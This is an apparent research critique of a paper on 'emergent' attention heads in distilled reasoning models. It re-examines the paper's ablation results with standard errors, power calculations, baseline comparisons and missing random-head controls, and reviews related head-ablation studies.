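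Removing emergent heads lowers all four of the 1.5B model's scores, but it raises three of the 7B model's scores and lowers one. The 7B results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing these heads "consistently degrades performance", which it illustrates with the 1.5B model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME'24.

Park and colleagues note that removing base-model heads can improve the 7B model, and they take this to mean that some heads that emerge in post-training are unimportant for reasoning or confuse the model as it looks for a solution. But base-model heads are by definition not emergent, so removing them cannot show whether emergent heads interfere with reasoning. The result for emergent heads is better evidence, since removing them raises the score from 40.0 to 53.3. However, removing either of the other two groups raises the score by almost the same amount, and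 one of those groups came from a general-knowledge quiz. Since removing three different sets of heads gives about the same improvement, the intact model's score of 40.0, which all three comparisons share, is worth checking.

### The intact models' scores

That score looks low. *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, Hugging Face's model card for a rival to DeepSeek's 7B model, reports that the DeepSeek model with all its heads in place scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 at the same temperature of 0.6. The three ablated versions in Park and colleagues' experiment scored 53.3, 53.3 and 50.0, which is hardly any gain over Hugging Face's result for the intact model.

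This doesn't prove that the 40.0 is wrong. The two teams used different evaluation software and perhaps different prompts, and an ablated model should be compared with an intact one run through the same pipeline. But 40.0 is 12 correct answers out of 30, and a few unlucky misses would be enough to make every row below it look much better by comparison.

On GPQA, the gap between the scores Park and colleagues measured and those reported elsewhere is wider, and no removal closes it. Hugging Face reports 52.4 for the 7B model on the Diamond subset, while Park and colleagues measured 35.3 with the model intact and at most 37.3 after a removal. For the 1.5B model, DeepSeek reports 28.9 on AIME 2024, close to Park and colleagues' 30.0, but 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, where they measured 18.6.

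A GPQA score of 18.6 is below the 25 expected from random guessing. Bad reasoning rarely pushes a working model below that level. More likely, some answers were cut off at the length limit or ended in a format the scoring software could not parse, and were marked wrong. If so, removing heads could change the score by changing how often the model finishes with a readable answer, whether or not its reasoning improves. The GPQA columns are therefore weak evidence about whether removing heads helps or harms reasoning.

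### The Qwen2.5-Math models

Qwen2.5-Math did not receive the distilled models' reasoning training, so removing emergent heads from it is a useful comparison. These heads are outside its own circuit. If the circuits are accurate, removing them should have little effect on its benchmark scores, and removing base-model heads should have a larger effect.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
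|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | none | 13.3 | 4.73 | 9.74 | 38.5 |
| | emergent | 9.01 | 4.58 | 7.82 | 35.6 |
| | base-model | 8.33 | 4.63 | 9.79 | 34.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5.38 | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 13.3 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 32.5 |
| | emergent | 6.67 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 43.3 |
| | base-model | 23.3 | 3.33 | 15.6 | 43.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 20.0 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 37.3 |

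The scores for the 1.5B model don't follow the whole-number pattern and are probably the most precise in the paper. A score of 9.01 on 30 questions would be 2.7 correct answers, so it must be an average over repeated attempts. The 0.05 is consistent with one correct answer in 1,920 attempts, or 64 attempts at each question.

The scores don't support Park and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2.5-Math is more sensitive to losing its base-model heads than its reasoning heads, which would be the reverse of what they saw in the distilled models. They take this reversal as confirmation that their circuits identify specific functional units rather than a single pool of heads that every model shares. The next table shows, for each model and test, the group of heads whose removal led to the lower score.

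| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | emergent | emergent | base-model | base-model |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base-model | emergent | emergent | base-model |
| Distilled 7B | equal | base-model | emergent | emergent |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | emergent | base-model | base-model | equal |

The described reversal would appear as "emergent" for a distilled model and "base-model" for the Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size. This pattern appears in two of the eight comparisons, AIME'24 at 1.5B and GPQA at 7B. GPQA at 1.5B shows the opposite pattern.

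Average scores for the 1.5B models also show no real difference between removing emergent heads and removing base-model heads, so there is no trend to reverse. With the four tests weighted equally, the distilled model averages 29.8 without its emergent heads and 29.6 without its base-model heads. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages are 14.25 and 14.24.

The AIME'24 results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B especially weaken the case for the circuits. Removing heads from outside the model's circuit lowers its score by 4.3 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points lost by removing heads from inside it. Either the emergent heads were already useful before post-training, or removing any five heads of this kind lowers the score by about that much. A control that removed random heads would have distinguished these explanations.

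The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more erratic. Removing its base-model heads adds three correct answers on AIME'24 but loses two on AIME'25, a different year of the same competition. Removing its emergent heads halves its AIME'24 score but raises its GPQA score by 5.1 points and its AMC score by 10.8 points, to 43.3. The AMC score also rises to 43.3 when the base-model heads are removed instead.

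Here too, the gains start from a suspiciously low baseline. The intact 7B model scores 32.5 on the AMC, below the 38.5 of a model in the same family that is less than a quarter of its size, and the two tie on AIME'24. All eight GPQA scores for the Qwen2.5-Math models, whether before or after heads are removed, are below chance.

Removing the TriviaQA heads has a similar effect to that seen in the distilled models. The 1.5B model's mathematics scores fall almost to zero, while the 7B model does as well as before or better on every test. The heads differ between models because each model has its own circuit for TriviaQA.

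### Heads from SFT and GRPO training

The remaining experiment uses heads that emerged when Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B themselves. It covers fewer tests but adds MATH.

| Heads changed | Intervention | AIME'24 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT | zero ablation | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SFT | scaled by 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | scaled by 0.5 | 3.33 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
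| GRPO on GSM8K | scaled by 1.3 | 3.33 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

Removing the SFT heads destroys the model's performance, but the paper is unclear about which model lost the heads, and the meaning of the result depends on that. The table is labeled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and its unablated row is that model before any SFT, with the same AIME'24 and AMC scores as in the earlier table. The text, however, suggests that the heads were removed from the SFT-trained copies. Park and colleagues say that they followed the same protocol as for the distilled models, where they removed emergent heads from the model that had acquired them, and that performance collapsed at checkpoint after checkpoint.

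The ablation was therefore probably run on SFT-trained models, while the paper states that the scaling was done on the baseline. If so, the ablation row should be compared with the same SFT checkpoint with all its heads, not with the baseline scores of 13.3, 38.5 and 56.0. The table omits that checkpoint's scores, which would probably be lower than the baseline's because the model got more problems newly wrong than newly right after SFT. Removing the heads would still be the main cause of the near-zero scores unless SFT alone had ruined the model almost completely.

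If the heads were actually removed from the baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would have depended on them before SFT, so it would be hard to call them a product of SFT.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads Park and colleagues removed, giving about 10 in the prose and around 5 in the caption. These are about 30% and 15% of the 34 emergent heads in the SFT circuit. The prose places the removed heads in the middle and late layers, but the five SFT heads that the paper lists by name are in layers 0, 3, 5, 7 and 11 of 28. Those five may not be the ones removed, and the description is not precise enough for anyone to repeat the experiment.

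The SFT model's scores fell surprisingly far compared with those of the distilled 1.5B model. Park and colleagues used SFT to approximate distillation, and the two methods produced similar numbers of emergent heads. Yet with some of its emergent heads removed, the distilled model answered one fewer question correctly on AIME'24 and six fewer on the AMC. The SFT result most closely resembles the effect of removing TriviaQA heads, after which both 1.5B models also scored near zero in mathematics. A small model would be expected to score near zero after losing any heads it needs to write coherently, so these scores don't establish that the SFT heads are reasoning heads.

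Scaling the heads disrupts the model less than removing them, and the baseline model still functions. Scaling the SFT heads to 1.3 times their normal strength raises the MATH score by 2.2 points and lowers the AMC score by 1.2 points, or one answer. The number of correct answers on AIME'24 falls from four to zero.

The GRPO heads come from the circuit after 100 steps of training on GSM8K. Park and colleagues report results only for weakening or strengthening these heads in the baseline model, not for removing them. Halving their strength raises MATH from 56.0 to 63.0 and the AMC from 38.5 to 42.1, but lowers AIME'24 from 13.3 to 3.33. The MATH gain is based on far more questions than any of the AIME gains. On a 500-question version of MATH, it would mean 315 correct answers instead of 280.

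The paper's explanation is that many of these heads serve AIME-style problems, so weakening them hurts AIME and frees the model to do better elsewhere. The last row of the table makes this hard to accept, because strengthening the same heads lowers AIME'24 to the same 3.33 and also raises MATH, to 60.2. If the heads helped with AIME problems and interfered with MATH, strengthening them should have had the opposite effect to weakening them. Only AMC follows that pattern, rising to 42.1 with weaker heads and falling to 30.1 with stronger ones. AIME problems may still need the heads at close to their normal strength, but that would not explain why MATH improves in both cases.

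Park and colleagues also scaled a single head, the only one to emerge in the circuit after 2,500 steps of GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k. When they scaled it to 1.3 times its normal strength, the MATH score rose slightly, the AMC score fell slightly and the AIME'24 score hardly changed.

They write that scaling heads in the baseline model gives trade-offs similar to those of GRPO. GRPO training on GSM8K raised scores on all three tests in its first 100 to 200 steps, from 13.3 to about 20 on AIME, from 38.6 to about 43 on the AMC and from 56 to about 67 on MATH. Later checkpoints lost part of these gains. Strengthening the heads reproduces only the rise on MATH. Halving them comes closer, with most of the gain on the AMC and over half of the gain on MATH, but this fits poorly with the idea that the heads became more important during training.

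### Size and head group

Removing heads lowers most scores for the two 1.5B models and raises most scores for the two 7B models. Each size has 24 scores after removal, one for each combination of model, group of heads (three) and test (four). For the 1.5B models, 22 scores are lower than the intact model's score, one is the same and one is higher by 0.05. For the 7B models, 16 are higher, three are the same and five are lower.

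The total number of correct answers across all 341 questions gives a rough idea of how much scores change. GPQA supplies 198 of them, so it strongly affects these totals.

| Model | Correct when intact | Without emergent heads | Without base-model heads | Without TriviaQA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 109 | −13 | −25 | −109 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 57 | −8 | −5 | −43 |
| Distilled 7B | 163 | +3 | +9 | +1 |
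| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | +17 | +11 | +8 |

Despite its striking rise on AIME'24, the distilled 7B model gains only one to nine correct answers across all 341 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains more, mostly on GPQA and the AMC, where its scores before removal look too low. The comparison between model sizes is also slightly uneven, because five or ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model.

At 1.5B, removing TriviaQA heads has a very different effect from removing emergent or base-model heads. Between the latter two groups, neither consistently has the larger effect at either size. Removing base-model heads does more damage than removing emergent heads in the distilled 1.5B model, but less in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At 7B, the larger gain comes from removing base-model heads in one model and emergent heads in the other.

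## Are the measured changes larger than chance?

When Park and colleagues removed emergent heads from the distilled 7B model, it went from 12 to 16 correct answers on AIME'24. These counts assume one answer per question, although the paper describes an average over several. This is an inference, but the scores strongly support it. If the model had answered each question 4 times, only about a quarter of the possible AIME scores would match a whole number of correct answers out of 30. All eight of the 7B model's AIME scores do, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times. The GPQA and AMC scores are also consistent with one answer per question if Park and colleagues truncated decimals instead of rounding, as they seem to have done in writing 26.6 for 8 out of 30.

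### Standard errors

The standard error of a difference is roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces. If two runs on $n$ questions each have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of correct answers, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a difference of about two standard errors. The 13.3-point gain on AIME'24 has a standard error of 12.8 points, so it is only about one standard error.

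The distilled 7B model's largest gain across all 341 questions is nine correct answers, from 163 to 172, when the base-model heads are removed. This gain of 2.6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 3.8. The standard error falls to 3.5 if it is calculated within each test and then combined, which accounts for the tests' different difficulty.

The next table gives the pooled changes in standard errors for the three models whose scores convert to whole numbers.

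| Model | Without emergent heads | Without base-model heads | Without TriviaQA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Distilled 1.5B | −1.1 | −2.1 | −12.7 |

None of the gains reaches two standard errors. The distilled 1.5B model gets 13 fewer answers right without its emergent heads. This loss is Park and colleagues' main evidence that distillation created heads the model needs, but it is also smaller than two standard errors. The collapse without the TriviaQA heads is far too large to be chance.

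These results don't show that the smaller effects are zero, because the tests are too short to detect them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5% level (80% power), a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

questions in each arm of the comparison. For a 5-point difference near a score of 50%, this is 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 independent questions per arm. The same formula gives the smallest difference that each test can reliably detect.

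| Test | Questions | Standard error near 50% | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's AIME | 30 | 12.9 points | 36 points |
| AMC | 83 | 7.8 | 22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5.0 | 14 |
| All four tests | 341 | 3.8 | 11 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.2 | 9 |
| GSM8K (test portion) | 1,319 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

### The gain on MATH

Halving the strength of the GRPO heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised its MATH score from 56.0 to 63.0, which is the best candidate for a real gain. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the gain is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 2.4% of such comparisons.

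Park and colleagues' tables contain 70 scores for models with altered heads, and each can be compared with the intact model's score. If none of the interventions had any effect, 70 independent comparisons would produce three or four significant differences on average at the 5% threshold. The chance of at least one as extreme as the MATH result would be about 80%. These figures are rough, since many comparisons share a baseline and some of the effects are plainly real. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 70. To be significant, the MATH gain would then have to exceed about 3.4 standard errors, or 10.5 points.

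A researcher who had predicted this one gain in advance could reasonably take it more seriously. Park and colleagues report no such prediction.

### Scores with nothing removed

Researchers usually control the randomness in a model's answers with a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was especially large on AIME'24 and on AMC'23, a 40-question version of the AMC. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

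Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the distilled 1.5B model 64 times with all its heads in place and published the individual scores. The model got 6 of the 30 AIME'24 questions right in one run and 13 in another. Two runs picked at random differ by four or more correct answers nearly one time in five. Differences as large as the 7B model's gain are therefore fairly common between runs of the intact 1.5B model.

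Zhu and colleagues also give a rule for the number of runs to average. If single runs have a standard deviation $s$, then keeping the average within $\epsilon$ points of the true value requires

$$N \ge \left(\frac{z\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 90% confidence. To get within 1 point for the distilled 7B model, they calculate 116 runs for AIME'24, 94 for AIME'25 and 28 for GPQA. Working backwards, single runs of this model have standard deviations of about 6.5, 5.9 and 3.2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured almost the same values on the two AIME tests, 6.3 and 5.9.

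Some variation remains after averaging. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that moving the distilled 7B model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME'24 score by up to 6 points. Zhu and colleagues found that AIME scores changed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the test that present its diagrams differently. On GPQA, reordering the options or moving the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. None of the three removals changed the distilled 7B model's GPQA score by more than about 2 points.

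Other researchers have failed to reproduce published gains as large as the AIME'24 one. The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests after further training the distilled 1.5B model with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran the OpenRS models with multiple seeds and found no statistically significant improvement.

Training is another source of random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings but different seeds. Their scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. Park and colleagues do not report repeating their SFT and GRPO training, so a second run might produce different emergent heads or a model that responds differently to losing them.

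### The intact 7B model's score

Park and colleagues' AIME'24 score of 40.0 for the intact distilled 7B model is well below Hugging Face's 51.3 and the three other scores in the next table. DeepSeek's official score in that table comes from Zhu and colleagues' paper.

| Measurement | Answers per question | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | apparently 1 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
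| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 | 52.3 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 64 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 55.5 | not given | 49.1 |

An average of 54.4 is about 16 correct answers. If the score of 40.0, which is 12 correct answers, came from an unlucky run, repeating the test with nothing removed would be expected to add about four. A score of 40.0 is roughly two standard deviations below the other measurements, which should happen in about one or two runs in a hundred. That is unusual but not extraordinary in a paper with dozens of scores.

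If Park and colleagues instead averaged over several answers, bad luck would be a much poorer explanation, because an average over even four answers has a standard deviation of only about 3 points. A fault in the prompt, length limit or scoring would then probably be lowering the intact model's score, and removing heads might help only by getting around that fault. The intact AIME'25 score, by contrast, looks normal, and there the three removals add zero, one and two correct answers.

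The MATH gain has a similar problem. In their appendix, Park and colleagues list the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 74.7 for that version on MATH-500 and 51.7 for the version without instruction tuning. The intact model's score of 56.0 is plausible for the version without instruction tuning but far too low for the instruction-tuned one. Over three runs, the scores of the version without instruction tuning had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If the answers to the 500 questions varied independently, chance could produce only 2.2, so something must have shifted many answers at once. If Park and colleagues' runs varied as much, the 7-point gain would be less than one standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

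### Comparing question by question

The standard errors above treat the two models as if they had answered different questions. In fact, the intact and ablated models take the same test, so a paired comparison can remove the differences in difficulty between questions. McNemar's test, the usual method for single answers, ignores every question on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If only the ablated model solves $b$ questions and only the intact model solves $c$, then

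$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

gives the difference in standard errors. Park and colleagues publish only totals, so $b - c$ is known but $b$ and $c$ separately are not.

For AIME'24, $b - c$ is 4. The evidence for a gain would be strongest if the ablated model solved four new questions and lost none. Even then, an exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better than the formula, gives a 12.5% probability of a split that uneven by chance. The gain therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, whatever the individual answers were.

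The pooled gain of nine answers would be significant only if the two models differed in correctness on at most 21 of the 341 questions. Two runs of the same intact model should differ on far more. If the model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, exactly one of two runs is correct with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Summed over a test, this is twice the variance of the number of correct answers in one run. The standard deviations from Zhu and colleagues' calculation imply about 8 differences on AIME'24, 6 on AIME'25 and 81 on GPQA, or 95 before counting the AMC. With 95 differences, a gain of nine answers is only 0.9 standard errors.

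Pairing helps much more when the models answer each question many times. With 64 answers per question from each model, the standard error from random sampling falls to about 1.2 points for a difference in AIME'24 scores. A true 13-point gain would clearly exceed that sampling error. The gain might still be specific to those 30 questions, and collecting more answers to them cannot rule that out.

To judge whether a gain would carry over to similar questions, a researcher calculates the change $d_i$ in each question's solution rate. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If that standard deviation were 20 points, detecting a 5-point average change with 80% power would take about 126 questions, instead of 1,570 per arm. The 20-point figure is only illustrative, but the example shows that the four tests Park and colleagues used could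 have enough questions with a better design.

### Lost reasoning or unreadable answers

Unreadable answers may explain the below-chance GPQA scores, and they can be common even in working models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a paper on reasoning in Greek, reports an extreme example in which one model left out the requested answer line 70% of the time, although it wrote its reasoning in the right language. Further training on the answer format reduced this to 26%.

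Removing heads can have a similar effect. Mishra recorded how often pruned models gave an answer in a readable format, separately from how often the answer was correct. After pruning guided by final-answer tokens, only 56 to 64% of the 1.5B models' answers were readable. When Mishra removed the same number of heads but ranked them by chain-of-thought tokens, over 97% were readable. Accuracy under the chain-of-thought ranking still fell to about half its normal level, so that drop came mainly from failing to solve the problems.

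Park and colleagues report no such breakdown. In one of their examples, intact Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeats the same equations without reaching a conclusion. Making such loops rarer could by itself raise the score. The length cut-off also matters, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that solutions close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Reporting how often the model reaches the token limit, repeats itself or omits an answer would make gains and collapses easier to interpret.

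### What random heads would show

Repeated runs can show that removing a group of heads changes the score, but not that those heads matter more than others. Testing that requires a random-head control, which researchers have used in other models but *Thinking Sparks!* lacks. They would remove many random groups of the same size, one at a time, and compare the effects with that of removing the emergent heads. With 19 random groups, for example, the emergent heads would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect if they were no different from random heads. One random group would not be enough, because it might include a head the model cannot work without.

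The random groups should also match the emergent heads in layer and typical output size. Otherwise a difference might only mean that heads in early layers, or heads with large outputs, do more damage when removed.

Chance also affects which heads researchers select. In Mishra's three repeats with the distilled 7B model, each with a different sample of problems, ranking heads by chain-of-thought tokens instead of answer tokens changed GSM8K accuracy by −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points. The models always output the most likely next token, so random token selection could not have caused the spread. With only one sample of problems, the experiment could have suggested either that ranking by chain-of-thought tokens raises accuracy or that it lowers it.

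### Zeros, averages and other replacements

The choice of replacement output can also change the result. In a small pilot on the distilled 1.5B model, Park and colleagues mean-ablated five emergent heads and, separately, five base-model heads. Either ablation lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. In the main experiment, the intact model scored about 66, so the two baselines for the same model and test differed by roughly five answers.

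They give several reasons for using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. They want to know what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and zeroing the heads tests this directly. Mean ablation would need a suitable set of reference texts, which is hard to assemble when solutions differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. They also found that mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups of heads, and cite earlier pruning studies that used zeros.

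The practical difficulty with reference texts is a valid objection to mean ablation, but its failure to distinguish the groups is a poor reason to reject it. The groups may be equally important, and choosing a method because it separates them favors the expected conclusion. Zero ablation did not separate them convincingly either. On the AMC, the two groups differed by five answers, or 0.8 standard errors.

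Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why replacing a head's output with zeros can exaggerate the head's importance. Ablation deletes the information that a component carries about the current input, but the replacement value can also distort the computation in later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a head normally outputs either 4 or 6. Replacing its output with 0 removes the information but also gives later layers a value they never encountered in training, and that value may cause their errors.

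One alternative, resample ablation, uses the head's output on another randomly chosen input. In the example, later layers would receive a familiar 4 or 6, though often the wrong one. Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_a(x), M(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Since $a^*$ is the same for every input, it carries no information about the current one. Replacing the output with zeros deletes the same information, so any extra damage it causes must come from the replacement value.

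The extra damage from zero, mean and resample ablation was large in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

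These percentages may not hold for large models writing thousands of tokens, but the argument applies to gains as well as losses. If a score rises only when a group of heads is zero-ablated, the zeros may be changing the input to later layers in a way that happens to help. If the score also rises under resample and optimal ablation, that is better evidence that the heads' information was causing errors. For optimal ablation, researchers should choose the constant to match the intact model's predictions, as Li and Janson do. Fitting it to correct answers would be a small amount of extra training, which could raise the score by itself.

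### A controlled test

A test of the 7B gains could use the same four benchmarks. The researchers would choose the heads using other problems, repeat the selection on several samples of those problems, and fix the lists and the main comparison before looking at any scores. They would then run the intact model repeatedly until its average AIME'24 score was stable, and look for a fault in the setup if that average stayed well below the 51 to 56 that others report.

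The experiment would have 23 conditions: the intact model, ablation of each of the three groups of heads from *Thinking Sparks!*, and ablation of each of 19 matched random groups. With 16 answers to each of the 341 questions, it would need about 125,000 solutions. The researchers would compare solution rates question by question, count unreadable and unfinished answers separately, and repeat the main conditions with resample or optimal ablation. They would then need to check any remaining gain on new problems.

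If removing the emergent heads raised the score more than removing any random group did, it would be worth investigating what those heads do. If removing random groups raised the score just as much, the model would seem to benefit from losing heads, regardless of which ones. If a stable baseline score were near 54 and the ablated models' scores stayed the same, there would be no gain on AIME'24 to explain.

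## How much does reasoning depend on a few heads?

Several groups have removed heads from other models, either one at a time or in ranked order, and most also removed random heads for comparison, a control that *Thinking Sparks!* lacks. Most heads are individually dispensable. In one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing 128 heads at once made no significant difference. But Mishra found a head whose removal cut a model's GSM8K score from about 60% to under 3%. This drop shows that the head is necessary, but it could be necessary for producing coherent text in general rather than for reasoning in particular.

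### One head at a time

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed whole layers from Qwen3-8B, one at a time, while the model solved GSM8K problems with one worked example in the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply without layer 6, 23 or 35, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases, and the pattern was similar with four worked examples. The researchers then removed the 32 heads in layer 35, the model's last, one by one.

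Ablating any one of certain heads lowers accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while ablating most of the others lowers it little or not at all. On the full GSM8K test, 60 points is nearly 800 questions, so chance cannot explain the loss. Song and colleagues conclude that a few reasoning heads dominate the final layer's role in multi-step reasoning.

Song and colleagues also noticed that removing heads in the same group had similar effects. Qwen3-8B uses grouped-query attention, with four query heads sharing each set of keys and values. Heads that share keys and values may have learned closely related functions, all of which the model needs. Alternatively, the removal may also have damaged the shared keys and values, in which case deleting any one head would disable all four. They do not say which parts of a head they deleted, so either explanation is possible.

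The layer's position also complicates the result. Layer 35 is the last attention layer, so its heads feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, whatever the model is writing. Ablating them could therefore disrupt other kinds of text as easily as calculations, but Song and colleagues tested these heads only on GSM8K.

Song and colleagues' own layer experiments give some reason to suspect a general fault. They removed layers from Qwen3-8B and scored it in different ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also did harm. They attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency. But the questions were the same under both kinds of scoring, so the late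 layers may simply be needed to produce readable text.

Removing heads in the same way had no comparable effect on a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues removed heads one at a time from layers 12, 18 and 30, and the largest losses in accuracy were about 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points respectively. Removing some heads in layer 18 raised accuracy slightly. For a model that scores about 80% on the full test, the standard error of the difference between two runs is roughly 1.6 points. If removing any one of 32 heads made no real difference, the largest measured loss would still typically be about 3 points. The reported losses are therefore about the size expected by chance, although Song and colleagues conclude that the distilled model relies heavily on a few specialised heads.

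The comparison between the two models is too loose to show that distillation spreads reasoning over more heads. The models come from different families, and the paper wrongly describes layer 30 as the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The obvious comparison would be a head-by-head test of the undistilled Llama model on the same problems, which the paper doesn't include.

Mishra's single-head results are even more extreme than those from layer 35. Removing one selected head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model. But removing one random head from an early layer of the 7B model also cut accuracy by 45 points, two-thirds of the loss from the selected head, so these results don't prove that reasoning depends on a single head.

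Mishra draws no conclusion from this probe, which seems right. The random head may have been an unlucky pick, or ablating any early head may do damage because every later layer depends on its output. Testing one random head can't distinguish these explanations, but testing several from the selected head's own layer could.

### Removing heads in ranked order

To test how many heads a model can lose before it fails, Mishra removed them cumulatively, starting with those ranked least important. Accuracy held at first, then fell sharply, and reached half its original level when 12 to 15% of the heads were gone (40 to 50 heads in a model with 336). Low individual scores are therefore poor predictors of the effect of removing many low-scoring heads together.

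The older models that Michel and colleagues pruned tolerated losing heads better, though they had to translate a sentence or make a single classification rather than write a long solution.

Zhang and colleagues computed their information-based ranking from the model's answers to 10 GSM8K questions. They call the heads with high joint scores composition-oriented and those at the other end of the ranking preservation-oriented. To test the ranking, they zeroed heads cumulatively in three orders: most composition-oriented first, most preservation-oriented first, and random. They left the first and last layers alone so that damage to the model's input or output stages would not obscure the differences between the orders.

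Losing composition-oriented heads did the most damage in Gemma3-12B-IT, and the same trend appeared in three sizes of Qwen3 and in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues present the results as curves and tick marks and do not state how large the gaps are.

The random order is a limited control because it does not account for layer. Composition-oriented heads lie mostly in the middle layers and preservation-oriented heads in the outer ones, while the random heads come from all layers. The experiment therefore partly compares middle layers with outer layers. Ablating all middle-layer heads first, regardless of score, might do nearly as much damage. Showing that the score itself matters would require comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer.

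Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, built that kind of control into their test of receiver heads. These are heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences of the chain of thought, often ones that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step. To find them, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence receives, on average, from sentences at least four places later. They then scored each head by the kurtosis of these values, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate. For $n$ sentences with attention $x_i$, mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$,

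$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar x}{s}\right)^4$$

In a solution of 50 sentences, a head that gives half of them twice as much attention as the other half has a kurtosis of 1, while a head that gives one sentence extra attention and the other 49 equal attention has a kurtosis of 48. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between scores from the two halves of the problems.

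Bogdan and colleagues ran the ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads, using 32 competition problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer, so the choice of layers could not explain a difference between the two ablations. The model attempted each problem 16 times under each condition.

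| Heads removed | Share of heads | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. With 128 heads removed, neither group's accuracy differed significantly from the intact model's. The gap between the groups was 3.9 points at 256 heads and 9.6 points at 512, where a comparison across the 32 problems gave a p-value of about 0.02. The gap was about the same when Bogdan and colleagues left out answers that ran past the token limit, so removing receiver heads did not do more harm simply because it made answers too long.

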